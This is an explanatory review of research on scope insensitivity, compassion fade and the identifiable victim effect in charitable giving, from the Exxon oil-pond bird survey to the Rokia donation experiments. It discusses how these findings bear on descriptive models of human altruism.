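# Scope insensitivity and identifiable-victim effects in models of human giving

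## What are scope insensitivity and the identifiable victim effect?

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value a cause, or give to it, about equally no matter how many people, animals or other units are at stake. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a specific, known victim than to unidentified victims with the same need. Psychologists and economists study both, mostly through surveys and small donation experiments.

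*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes a simple case of scope insensitivity. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, people offered no more to save 200 polar bears than others offered to save 100. Surveys about environmental goods give similar results. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* reports that people in four western US states valued protecting all 57 wilderness areas only 28% more than protecting one, and in a much-quoted survey about birds drowning in oil ponds, answers varied even less with the number of birds.

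The usual illustration of the identifiable victim effect is Jessica McClure, "Baby Jessica", a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family over $700,000. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) notes that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. Those children are statistical victims, meaning people whom a donor knows only as a number, or whose identities are not yet determined. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction between individual and statistical lives in 1968. The McClure case is weak evidence by itself, because nobody asked the same public to help statistical victims at the same time. Many experiments have since reported the effect, but Maier and colleagues found no sign of it when they repeated one of the best-known studies in 2024, according to *Sympathy and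 callousness*, a page in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

### Two comparisons under one name

Researchers use "identifiable victim effect" both for comparisons of an identified victim with an unidentified one and for comparisons of one victim with many. Baby Jessica differs from the statistical children in both ways, and many experiments also vary both at once. For example, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) compared gifts for Rokia, an African girl shown in a picture, with gifts in response to facts about mass hunger.

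Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, pulled the two apart. They told 247 students in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, and said that a drug costing 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) would save the child, or all eight. Some students learned nothing more about the children. Others learned ages, or ages and names, or saw pictures as well. The students then said how much they would contribute. These are the averages, in shekels, for the least and the most identified versions:

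| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No identifying details | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age, name and picture | 83.90 | 43.48 |

The table shows the effect of identification down each column and the effect of the number of victims along each row. An experiment that compares one pictured child with an anonymous crowd changes both at once (bottom left versus top right), so it cannot show which change produced the gap. In this table, identification raised the average for one child but not for eight, a pattern called the singularity effect. The averages are imprecise, because each version had only about thirty readers and the spread of individual answers was about as large as the averages themselves. A single child described only by age also drew less (26.45) than one with no description.

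The bottom row also shows a fall from one child to eight. Compassion fade is a drop in sympathy or giving as the number of victims grows, and Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) argue in *Compassion Fade* that it can begin with the second victim. Compassion fade is a stronger claim than scope insensitivity, which requires only that the response stay flat as the number grows.

Erlandsson distinguishes "weak" and "strong" tests of the identifiable victim effect. A weak test compares helping three identified patients with helping three unidentified ones. A strong test compares helping one identified patient with helping three unidentified ones, so favouring the identified patient means saving fewer lives. Someone could easily show the effect in the weak test but not in the strong one, if they favour identified victims only when the number of lives saved is the same.

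Even when the number of victims is held fixed, it is hard to vary identification alone, because a name or photograph also carries information. A donor may respond to a victim's age or face rather than to the fact that the victim is a particular person. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by telling donors nothing about the victim. In their laboratory game, some students kept $10 and others lost theirs, and each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost. Some givers drew the other student's number from a bag before deciding how much to share, and others drew it just afterwards. Even with so little identification, students who had already drawn the number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the rest.

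### The number in need and the number helped

In discussing scope insensitivity, it is easy to confuse the number of people in need with the number a given act would help. If $5 feeds one child for a week, it does so whether a thousand children are hungry or a million. A donor who gives $5 in both cases treats equal benefits equally, so giving the same amount is not an error in itself. The size of a famine can still matter indirectly, because in a small one other donors may already have paid for the cheapest and most urgent help. A donor who gives less for that reason is responding to how much the next $5 would achieve, not to the number in need.

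In Kogut and Ritov's study, by contrast, the same 1.5 million shekels for a drug saves either one child or eight, so a donor who ignores the number of children ignores an eightfold difference in how much good each shekel does. Whether the donor should give eight times as much is less clear. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion titled *scope insensitivity* imagines being willing to spend $100 to save 10 swans from a gruesome death, and asks whether saving 100 swans must then be worth $1,000. The commenter suspects that people are thinking about marginal utility (each further dollar hurts the giver more than the last) and about their fair share of a cost that others should also bear. Economists' scope tests usually check only whether people value a larger amount of a good more than a smaller amount, not whether the value rises in proportion.

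When the number of people in need changes but the number helped does not, it makes sense for willingness to help to stay the same. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) describe an earlier experiment about sending clean water to a refugee camp. The water would save 4,500 lives in every version, but people were less willing to send it when the camp held 250,000 refugees than when it held 11,000. This is psychophysical numbing: a life saved counts for less when more lives are at risk, just as a light is harder to notice in a bright room. The camp's size was no reason to be less willing to help, unless people doubted that the water would work as well in the larger camp.

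Researchers don't consistently distinguish the number of individuals in need from the number to be helped when they discuss scope insensitivity. Two papers use the term in studying "unit asking", a technique in which fundraisers ask what a person would give for one individual before asking about the whole group. *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* starts from the observation that people fail to adjust their help to the number of individuals in need, while *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* works with the number to be helped.

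### What the experiments measure

Willingness to pay is the most a person says they would give for a stated benefit. Surveys use it for things that nobody sells, such as a protected wilderness, and a careful question can state exactly how much a programme would deliver. Its weakness is that respondents don't actually pay. Hypothetical donations ("how much of this $5 would you give?") are closer to ordinary charity, but they don't involve real payment either. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, in which people typically gave between 1 and 1.5 times as much in hypothetical situations as in real ones. The brain-imaging study *Altruism costs* also found that real and hypothetical choices differed.

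Exaggeration in hypothetical giving distorts a comparison mainly when it affects one side more than the other, and it may do so here. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues asked Swedish students about giving up to 70 kronor to one starving child or to two. With imaginary money, the students gave an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. With real coins, a different group of students gave 24.5 and 21.5. The gap shrank from 11.4 kronor to 3, and the smaller gap is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. Chance differences between the two groups of students could explain some of the shrinkage, but the result is still a reason to trust hypothetical gaps less than real ones. In *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, larger groups of victims lowered both what people intended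 to give and what they gave.

Experiments with real donations have limits too. Participants usually give from a few dollars that the experimenter has just handed them, which they may part with more easily than their wages. That sum also caps their donations. In a second experiment, Small and Loewenstein paid passers-by in Pittsburgh $5 for a survey and then invited them to give some of it towards a house for a needy family. Of those who read that the charity had already chosen the family, 49.2% gave all $5, so the experiment couldn't measure how many of them would have given more.

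Researchers use ratings of sympathy and distress to measure the feelings behind a gift, but a high rating requires no sacrifice, and most people know which answer looks decent. Kogut and Ritov warn that social norms may make ratings of empathy less sensitive for this reason, and expect ratings of distress to be less affected. Ratings also don't always change with donations. In the first Rokia experiment, donations differed between the conditions, but rated feelings did not differ significantly. Västfjäll and colleagues tried to avoid the problems with ratings by recording activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling. This prevents polite answers from distorting the measure, but a sign of slight pleasure doesn't show that someone has decided to help.

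Results depend on both what researchers measure and how they present the options. In separate evaluation, each person judges one option alone, while in joint evaluation they judge the options side by side. The polar-bear result came from separate evaluation, but people who saw both projects together offered almost twice as much for 200 bears as for 100.

Researchers compare results measured in dollars, kronor and rating points by converting them to a common scale, the effect size d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual scores. In the laboratory game, the averages were $3.42 and $2.12, a difference of $1.30, and the standard deviation within the groups was about $2.19, so d = 1.30 / 2.19, or roughly 0.59. In the Pittsburgh experiment, people gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the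 family and $2.33 when it had not, with a standard deviation of about $2.28, so d was roughly 0.26. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a d of 0.26, the two groups overlap heavily, so many people in the lower-giving group gave more than many people in the higher-giving group.

### Describing what people do

Descriptive models of giving predict what people do, whereas normative models set a standard for what they ought to do, such as valuing every life equally. The two are easy to confuse here because the word "bias" suggests a known right answer. Small and colleagues argue that no correct amount exists for a gift to a stranger, so nobody can say that people give too much to the known victim or too little to the statistical ones, only that they "care inconsistently". *Cues Attention and Charitable Giving* presents a recent descriptive model in which donors care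 about consequences but cannot attend to everything about a charity at once, so whatever the setting brings to mind influences their choice.

The simplest descriptive model fits on one line:

help if *w* × *B* > *c*

Here *B* is the benefit to the other person, *c* is the cost to oneself, and *w* is the altruistic weight, the number by which a person multiplies another's benefit when making a decision. Suppose a $5 gift is worth $80 to the recipient. A donor with *w* = 0.1 values that benefit at $8, which is more than $5, and so gives. If *w* were 0.05, the donor would value it at only $4 and keep the money.

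The two patterns affect different parts of this rule. If a gift helps *n* people equally, *B* should grow in proportion to *n*. A common way to model scope insensitivity is to replace *n* with *n*^*a*, where *a* is the sensitivity exponent. At *a* = 1 value is proportional to the number of people helped, at *a* = 0 the number makes no difference, and at *a* = 0.5 a hundred people count as ten. The identifiable victim effect makes *w* larger for the known victim. The rule does not include the number of people in need. If a model needs that number to predict what donors do, then donors either respond to something besides the good their gift does or believe that money is less effective in a large crisis.

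Anyone who fits a model to human choices infers *w* and *a* from what people give, so the estimates reflect whatever influenced the giving. If gifts rise in proportion to *w*, the Pittsburgh donations imply a weight about a quarter higher for a family that the charity has already chosen than for one it is about to choose from the same list, although neither family needs a house more than the other. The estimate of *a* can also be wrong if the data record how many people were hungry but not how many each gift fed. Sensible donors who gave $5 every time would then appear to have an *a* near zero. An artificial caring agent, meaning an AI system whose objective includes the welfare of others, could use that estimate in decisions where its own act might help one person or a million.

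## How much does willingness to help rise with numbers?

Much of the evidence on numbers comes from environmental economics, not from studies of charity. Economists in that field use surveys to measure willingness to pay, a method called contingent valuation. When people use a place for fishing or sailing, economists can compare the survey answers with what visitors spend. They can't do this for non-use value, the worth people attach to a place or species they never expect to see, but they can check whether people say they would pay more to protect more of it.

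### Birds in oil ponds

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. That same year a US appeals court held that polluters could owe compensation for lost non-use value if it could be measured reliably. Exxon hired economists at Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to test whether surveys could do so. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported two experiments. The idea for the more famous one came from a newspaper article reporting that more birds had died in ponds of waste oil in the middle of the United States than in the Alaskan spill. Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass such a simple test.

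The team recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Each filled in one of three versions of a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl that landed in the ponds and died. A proposed regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and oil companies would pass the cost on to households through higher prices. After being reminded to consider their income, expenses and other uses for the money, respondents wrote down the most that their household "would agree to pay each year" for the nets. The versions differed only in the number of birds and the corresponding share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl.

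| Birds dying each year without nets | Share of the region's waterfowl, as described | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $88 | $25 |

The nets would save all of these birds, so each step up the scale meant ten times as many birds in need and ten times as many saved. The average household offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, or 4 cents a bird, and $88 to save 200,000, or less than a twentieth of a cent a bird.

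Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations between $132 and $187. A rough calculation from these and the averages puts the true gap between the smallest and largest versions between −$21 and +$37. A hundredfold increase in birds therefore raised the average offer by half at most, though the survey can't show that people valued the three programmes exactly equally. If value is proportional to *n*^*a*, the averages of $80 and $88 imply a sensitivity exponent of about 0.02, and even the top of the range implies less than 0.1.

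These averages leave out 350 of the 1,205 respondents. Most of the 350 gave no number or wrote zero as a protest, and the rest named sums that the team judged implausibly high. Other rules for cleaning the data didn't change the conclusion. The team also estimated the averages with statistical models that allowed for traits such as age and hunting experience. One model gave $59, $59 and $71. Another, which fitted the data less well, gave $81, $80 and $123. Only in that model was the average for the largest programme significantly higher than the others, and the threshold for significance was lenient.

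In the companion experiment, which has drawn much less attention, another 1,607 people valued a network of emergency centres that would limit the damage from oil spills. Some were told that the centres would deal only with spills under 50,000 gallons, and others that they would deal with larger spills too. People were not willing to pay more for the larger programme, and when they named their own figure they offered more, on average, for the smaller one. The way of asking made a bigger difference than the programme. When the team named a price of $1,000 a year and asked for a yes or no, 34% agreed to pay it, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure offered at least that much. Such answers are hard to read as a price that people already had in mind.

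The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules on compensation for oil spills, convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) called the bird result "very striking". They expected people to value each further bird somewhat less than the one before. But people put a nontrivial value on the first 2,000 birds and none on the rest, which the panel found hard to reconcile with rational choice.

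They also considered an objection to the questionnaire. Both "much less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" sound like very little, so respondents may have regarded the programmes as essentially the same, which would be reasonable for someone who cares about the waterfowl population as a whole. But the questionnaire also gave the absolute numbers for anyone who cared about individual birds, so the objection implies that respondents attended to the percentage and overlooked the number of birds. The data allow a partial check. If people were paying to protect the population, those who thought the nets would make no significant difference to it should have offered less. Desvousges and colleagues found no significant difference between these respondents' offers and those of the others, although their estimates were too imprecise to settle the point.

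The panel (Arrow and colleagues) concluded that a careful contingent valuation survey could give courts a starting point for assessing damages, but it put the burden of proof on whoever designed the survey. It listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that would make a survey unreliable. Economists turned this into the scope test. They ask one group to value a smaller amount of a good and another group to value a larger amount of the same good, and the survey passes if the second group offers significantly more.

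### Do careful surveys pass?

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, concedes that a survey can produce answers that do not rise with the numbers involved. The dispute is over whether good design can usually prevent this. Critics had asserted that there were few tests comparing separate groups other than their own. Carson found more than 30 and argues that insensitivity is not the typical result.

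Part of the defence is that a survey can make sensible people look insensitive to scope in several ways. Respondents may take a vaguely described good as a symbol of something larger, such as "the environment", and value that instead. They may doubt that the programme will deliver what it promises. They may also measure the good differently from the researcher, as the critics of the bird survey suspected. Carson gives the example of a habitat that shelters five endangered species. A researcher tells one group that buying the land will protect all five, and tells another that it will protect two. People in the second group may reason that buying the land would protect all five anyway, and so offer the same amount as the first group.

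The argument began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Textbooks have repeated this as fact. Carson read the values off Kahneman's published graph and found that people offered about 50% more for all the lakes. He also found that nobody had published a statistical test of the difference. Robert Mitchell and Carson had meanwhile compared two similar surveys, one on water quality across the whole country and one on a single region, and found a large gap between the values.

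Carson's reading corrects the earlier account of the Ontario result, but the result still doesn't look like a strong response to numbers. If Muskoka holds only a small part of the province's lakes, 50% more money is a small increase for adding the rest. A critic and a defender can each find support in the same graph because they are asking different questions about it.

Researchers on both sides of the dispute have worked for parties with a financial stake in it. Exxon paid for the bird survey, and the State of Alaska employed many of the method's defenders. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists on the bird survey, says Exxon put no pressure on the team, although Desvousges thanked the company's staff for "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research". After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, BP financed a book of criticism, while John Whitehead, an economist who has defended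 the method at length, worked on a valuation study for the State of Florida's case against BP. These ties don't make a result wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at what each side counts as a pass.

### How much more is enough?

Economists' scope tests usually check for statistical significance, which depends partly on how many people take part. In a footnote to the bird survey, Desvousges and colleagues calculate that the difference between $59 and $71 in their preferred model would have been significant if the groups had been at least twice as large. With the same answers from more shoppers, the survey would have passed the scope test, even though the difference was only $12 for another 198,000 birds.

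Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, object that passing a scope test shows only that people respond to the amount, not that they respond enough. They found no way to judge the size of the response in the great majority of published scope tests. Of the three where they could judge it, two showed an inadequate response. The third, by David Chapman and colleagues, had passed the standard test, but Desvousges, Mathews and Train argue that its response was still too small to be explained by diminishing value or the availability of substitutes. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the criticism was invalid because the critics had misinterpreted their study.

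Desvousges, Mathews and Train recommend an adding-up test to judge whether willingness to pay rises enough with scope, without picking an arbitrary threshold. Suppose one group would pay $60 to clean up two lakes, and another would pay $50 to clean up the first lake alone. A third group is told that the first lake is already clean and says what it would pay to clean up the second. If people value the lakes consistently, that answer should be about $10. An answer of $50 would be inconsistent, because the two lakes would be worth $100 when priced separately but $60 when priced together. The test allows for diminishing value because the third group prices the second lake with the first already clean.

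Carson had objected that earlier tests of this sort depend on strong extra assumptions, which the goods in these surveys are unlikely to satisfy. The tests also need precise estimates, because they combine the errors in three averages. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, criticizes a later application by Desvousges, Mathews and Train for imprecision. Their key estimate was $434, with a margin of error running from $234 to $2,062, while the survey they had modelled theirs on gave $279, with a margin from $245 to $328. Whitehead says that the failure they found does not hold up when the averages are estimated in other ways, and also admits to an embarrassing statistical error in an earlier attempt to show this.

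Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, proposes a simpler measure, the scope elasticity. This is the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when the amount of the good rises by 1%. If value follows *n*^*a*, the elasticity is the exponent *a*. Simulations suggested that elasticities should normally lie between 0 and 1, and estimates from several real surveys fell within that range.

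That is an easy standard to meet, though. Any response between none and full proportionality meets it, including the bird survey's 0.02. An elasticity is useful because it lets readers see and debate the size of the response, but it doesn't settle the debate.

Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) tried to apply a stricter standard in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, their chapter in the BP-funded book. The chapter reviews scope tests on goods with non-use value and sorts them into passes, failures and mixed results. It also considers elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds for an adequate response. For ten times as many birds, people would pay 58% more at 0.2 and about three times as much at 0.5. Whitehead replies that neither threshold has an objective basis. Whitehead reads many of the "mixed" results as passes under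 specified conditions, and at least one study in the "fail" column reports in its abstract that it passed.

Even the stricter exponent of 0.5 is well below the 1 that proportionality would require, but neither side expects people to pay a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds. Households have limited budgets and other causes to support, and both sides accept that each further unit may be worth less. They disagree about how far below 1 a sensible exponent can be.

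Sensitivity to scope also depends a good deal on whether people judge the options separately or jointly. External scope tests show each person only one option. Boyle points out that shoppers never face this task, since a shop puts the small and large packets on the same shelf. He cites a comparison in which surveys that had people choose among several options found more sensitivity to scope than a parallel contingent valuation survey did. This matches the polar-bear experiment, in which people offered more for 200 bears than for 100 only when they saw both projects. Burrows and colleagues exclude such internal tests from their review because people who have already valued one amount may adjust the next merely to look consistent. Whitehead considers the exclusion arbitrary, because economists rely on repeated choices elsewhere in the field. Both may be right. People who see two numbers together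 know that the larger should count for more, but that is weak evidence of what they do when they see only one appeal.

Economists still disagree about contingent valuation. The OECD, which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on economic policy, says the method remains controversial despite thousands of studies. Jerry Hausman, a critic since the years after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, called it "hopeless" in 2012.

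### The same rescue in a larger crisis

The surveys described so far varied how much good a programme would do. In research on human lives, psychologists have often kept that benefit constant and varied only the size of the crisis. The standard example is the refugee-camp experiment that David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 1997. People were less willing to send water that would save 4,500 lives to a camp of 250,000 people than to a camp of 11,000.

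One of two ways to describe this result is as psychophysical numbing, or diminishing sensitivity as the numbers grow. Suppose, for illustration, that how bad a disaster feels is proportional to the square root of the number of people it threatens. Saving 4,500 people in the small camp lowers the number at risk from 11,000 to 6,500, and the square root falls from about 105 to 81. In the large camp, the square root falls only from 500 to 495.5. The same rescue therefore feels about five times as valuable in the small camp, even though the person judging it has no view about proportions.

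Proportion dominance is the tendency to respond more to the share of victims an act would save than to the number it would save. The water would save 41% of the people in the small camp and 1.8% of those in the large one. On this account, people see a good part of one problem solved and very little of the other. The share saved and the number at risk changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

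It also doesn't show that anyone would sacrifice lives for a higher percentage. In what Erlandsson calls a weak test, both options save the same number of lives, so the share can act as a tie-breaker and nobody dies because of a preference for the smaller camp. A strong test would offer a choice such as saving 4,500 of 11,000 people or 6,000 of 250,000. Someone who still preferred the smaller camp would be choosing to save 1,500 fewer people.

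In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) applied the same design to animals, with numbers a tenth as large. They told 181 American students that a hurricane had destroyed the breeding platforms of an at-risk population of wood storks, and that local groups wanted to build 450 new ones. The number of new platforms was the same in both versions, but the population was 1,100 storks in one and 25,000 in the other. The students said how likely they were to volunteer and how much they would consider donating, up to $50.

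| | 1,100 storks | 25,000 storks |
|---|---|---|
| Students who called themselves environmentalists | $18.08 | $19.00 |
| Other students | $14.46 | $9.49 |

Students who were not environmentalists intended to give about a third less when the population was larger (d of roughly 0.4), and they were also less willing to volunteer. Environmentalists hardly responded to population size. Across all the students, however, neither measure fell significantly, and for donations the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Only 57 students were environmentalists, so the estimate of their response is also rough. Markowitz and colleagues do note a similar pattern in the refugee research, where people who placed a high value on saving lives showed no proportion dominance.

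Donors may care about the survival of a stork population as well as about individual birds, and 450 platforms do much more to sustain a population of 1,100 than one of 25,000. Giving less in the larger case could then be sensible. This is harder to argue for refugees, unless donors want to preserve a camp or a community as well as the people in it. So although the stork version shows the same pattern, it is weaker evidence of a mistake.

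Proportions also matter in comparisons of one victim with many. A single child in an appeal is the whole group the reader has in mind, so helping that child can look like solving 100% of the problem. Markowitz and colleagues cite work by Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein which found that this perception accounts for part of the preference for identified victims.

### From one victim to several

Compassion fade requires an actual fall in giving, which Västfjäll and colleagues found when they asked Swedish students to help either one starving child or two. The number in need and the number who would benefit both went from one to two, but what the gift could achieve may not have changed, since 20 kronor buys the same amount of food for two children to share as for one. A donor who thinks this way has no reason to give more for two, so giving the same amount would not count as insensitivity.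 Only the fall needs explaining, and it was 3 kronor when the study used real money.

The study also found that people who felt more strongly about the children valued their lives more, whether the researchers measured feelings by self-report or physiological recordings. When the researchers described several children in a more unified way, the fade reversed. They found the pattern again in scenarios framed as losses. The reversal suggests that the number of children alone does not lower the response, since changing only the description can undo the effect.

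The broadest evidence comes from *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis by Marcus Butts and colleagues (2019) that pools 95 separate samples totaling 13,259 people. People helped less when there were more victims. Larger groups also reduced two possible motives for helping: the good feeling donors expected from giving and the difference they thought their help would make. Empathic concern, meaning sympathy for the victims, did not fall significantly, even though the effect is called compassion fade.

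Given the finding about perceived impact, some donors may give less to a large group because they believe their money will do less there. Pooling the experiments can't separate these donors from those who expect the same benefit but care about it less. The average also mixes different kinds of comparison. The size of the victim group may be the number of people the gift would help or the number who share the need, and in some experiments the single victim has a name and a face while the group has neither.

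The true decline may also be smaller than the published average. The experiments average about 140 people each. With 140 people split into two equal groups, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is about 0.33 or more, so small true effects reach significance mainly when chance exaggerates them. If researchers are quicker to publish significant results, an average over the published experiments will overstate the decline, however many people it covers.

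Willingness to help does not always fall as numbers rise, and Markowitz and colleagues review several exceptions. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich found no significant difference between donations for one panda and for four when people saw photographs, though they showed the same photograph four times, so people may not have pictured four animals. In another study, people supported climate policy more after reading about the effects of climate change on all polar bears than on a single bear. Other researchers found a decline only among some participants, such as people who rely more on intuition than on analysis. In Markowitz and colleagues' own polar-bear experiment, students who did not call themselves environmentalists gave less for the whole population than for one named bear, while environmentalists gave similar amounts for both. The named bear differed from the population in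 identity as well as number, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

In Kogut and Ritov's experiment, students given no identifying details offered almost as much for eight sick children as for one. Students given the children's ages, names and pictures offered far less for the eight than for the one. In that study, the large drop occurred only when the children were identified, but giving responded weakly to numbers even when they were not.

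The weak response to numbers is therefore better established than the decline in giving. It appears in surveys and donation experiments, for animals and for people, and in the bird survey it held across a hundredfold range in which the good done grew along with the number. Even economists who defend valuation surveys do not claim that people respond in proportion. The decline appears on average in the pooled experiments, but in individual studies it often appears only for some people or some descriptions, and it was smaller with real money in the one direct comparison with imaginary money. It is therefore safe to model people who judge one appeal at a time with an exponent well below 1, but assuming that a second victim makes them give less would require more evidence.

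## Do people give more to an identified victim?

In the 1968 essay that distinguished individual from statistical lives, Thomas Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that the post office would be "swamped with nickels and dimes" to save her. He thought few people would shed a tear or reach for a chequebook if they heard that, without a sales tax, hospitals in Massachusetts would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die of preventable causes. Some of those patients might gain decades of life, although the girl would gain a few months at most.

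Schelling attributed the difference to the "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe" that a particular person's death stirs, most of which disappears when the deaths are statistical. But Schelling had no data, and the two cases in the example differ in several ways at once. We are told the girl's age and hair colour, she will certainly die soon without help, and the operation would solve her whole problem. The hospital patients are anonymous, nobody knows which of them will die, and helping them means paying a tax instead of posting a gift.

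### Four possible causes

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tried to take this mixture apart. They listed four differences between known and statistical victims, any of which might explain why people treat them differently:

- **Vividness.** News reports tell people a great deal about a child in a well and nothing about a child who might one day fall into one.
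- **Certainty.** A known victim will usually die without help, while statistical deaths are only probable.
- **Proportion.** If 120 people are likely to die in plane crashes this year, they are a tiny share of the millions who fly. Once a plane carrying 120 people has crashed, they are 120 out of 120.
- **Timing.** People rescue a known victim after something has gone wrong, when blame is easier to assign, but they protect statistical victims beforehand.

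Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in one of these respects and had 86 people rate how much each scenario deserved the government's attention. To test vividness, they described an injured motorist either as "a person" or as a young secretary on her way to visit her parents. To test proportion, they described a road safety programme that would save either all 25 of the people who die each year at one interchange or 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. The table shows how many people rated the scenarios as each explanation predicts.

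| Difference tested | Rated as predicted | Rated the opposite way | Rated equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Proportion | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Timing | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Another 41 people saw the paired scenarios side by side. The preference for certain victims largely disappeared (11 to 8), but the preference for saving a larger proportion remained (21 to 3, with 17 indifferent). People seem willing to defend that preference even when they can see that both options save the same number of lives.

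A second experiment, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, tested vividness more strongly. People read a news story about a survivor trapped in a collapsed garage and said how strongly they would support closing a busy freeway to make the rescue safer. Some read only about "a man" or "a woman", others learned the victim's job and family circumstances, and others also saw a photograph. Support did not rise consistently with detail, and people said they cared least about the victims in the photographs, though the differences could be due to chance. Proportion again had the clearest effect, but this time it narrowly missed statistical significance. Jenni and Loewenstein wondered whether "percentage of reference group saved effect" would be a more accurate name for the phenomenon.

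The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Participants rated government priorities, which is a less emotional task than answering an appeal, and gave no money. Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledge that a programme that eliminates all deaths at one interchange may also sound more believable or better value than one that saves 25 lives somewhere in the country. Kogut and Ritov later suggested that vividness might have failed to show an effect because each respondent judged several victims in quick succession, which may have felt more like judging a group than meeting one person.

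### A recipient chosen before the gift

Small and Loewenstein doubted that proportion fully explained the effect. Their laboratory game is the cleanest test of identification. Students drew the recipient's number either before or after deciding how much to give. Both versions had one recipient, who had lost $10, and the giver learned nothing else about that person. Vividness, need, and the number or proportion of victims therefore couldn't explain any difference in giving.

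Drawing the number first raised the amount people gave but had little effect on whether they gave at all. Among students who drew first, 46.1% gave away at least half of their $10, compared with 18.9% of the others. The share who gave nothing was similar, at 15.4% among those who drew first and 18.9% among the others.

The letter in the Pittsburgh experiment came from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses with needy families. It described four families on the waiting list without naming them or saying which one the charity had chosen or would choose. When the charity had already chosen a family, 69.5% of people gave something, compared with 56.9% when it had not. Donors might have trusted the charity more when its plans were further along. That explanation doesn't apply to the laboratory game, where the draw was bound to happen and involved no charity.

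The design is better than the evidence it has produced so far. The laboratory result came from 37 students in one condition and 39 in the other. The researchers assigned whole sessions, not individual students, to each condition, so one talkative or sullen group could have influenced the comparison. The Pittsburgh result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two positive results from one research team make the effect plausible but don't establish how large it is.

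### Rokia and the statistics

The best-known experiments used a much starker contrast. Small and colleagues paid people on a university campus in Pennsylvania $5 for an unrelated survey and gave them a letter from Save the Children. One version showed Rokia's picture and described her briefly. The other gave facts about hunger, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Both letters said that donations would help relieve the food crisis in southern Africa and Ethiopia, so a dollar did the same good whichever letter the donor had received.

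The four studies varied what else people read or did before giving. These are the average donations out of $5:

| Study and condition | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: letter alone | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Study 1: after a lesson about the effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |
| Study 2: after a lesson, in two wordings | $1.12 and $1.00 | $1.43 and $1.37 |
| Study 3: letter alone | $1.14 | $2.38 |
| Study 3: Rokia and statistics together | – | $1.43 |
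| Study 4: after calculating | $1.54 | $1.19 |
| Study 4: after describing feelings | $1.45 | $2.34 |

In Study 1, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with Baby Jessica as an example. Without the lesson, people gave Rokia an average of $1.66 more than they gave the statistical victims, a large difference (d of roughly 0.9). With it, the gap shrank to 10 cents, almost entirely because people gave less to Rokia. Gifts to statistical victims barely rose, and average giving across both letters fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

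Participants might have read "more strongly" as a hint that people give too much to individuals. Study 2 tested this by telling half of its 99 participants that people react *less* strongly to statistics. Donations were low with both wordings, and the remaining advantage for Rokia was not significant. This is some evidence that the wording didn't drive the result, but only about 25 people read each combination of lesson and letter, so the study could have detected only a large effect of wording.

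Study 3, with 159 participants, replaced the lesson with the statistics themselves. Adding them to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43, close to what the statistics drew alone. If sympathy for Rokia and knowledge of the famine both encouraged giving, the two together should have drawn the largest gifts. The numbers may have made people calculate instead of feel, or made $5 seem tiny compared with the need. The results fit either explanation.

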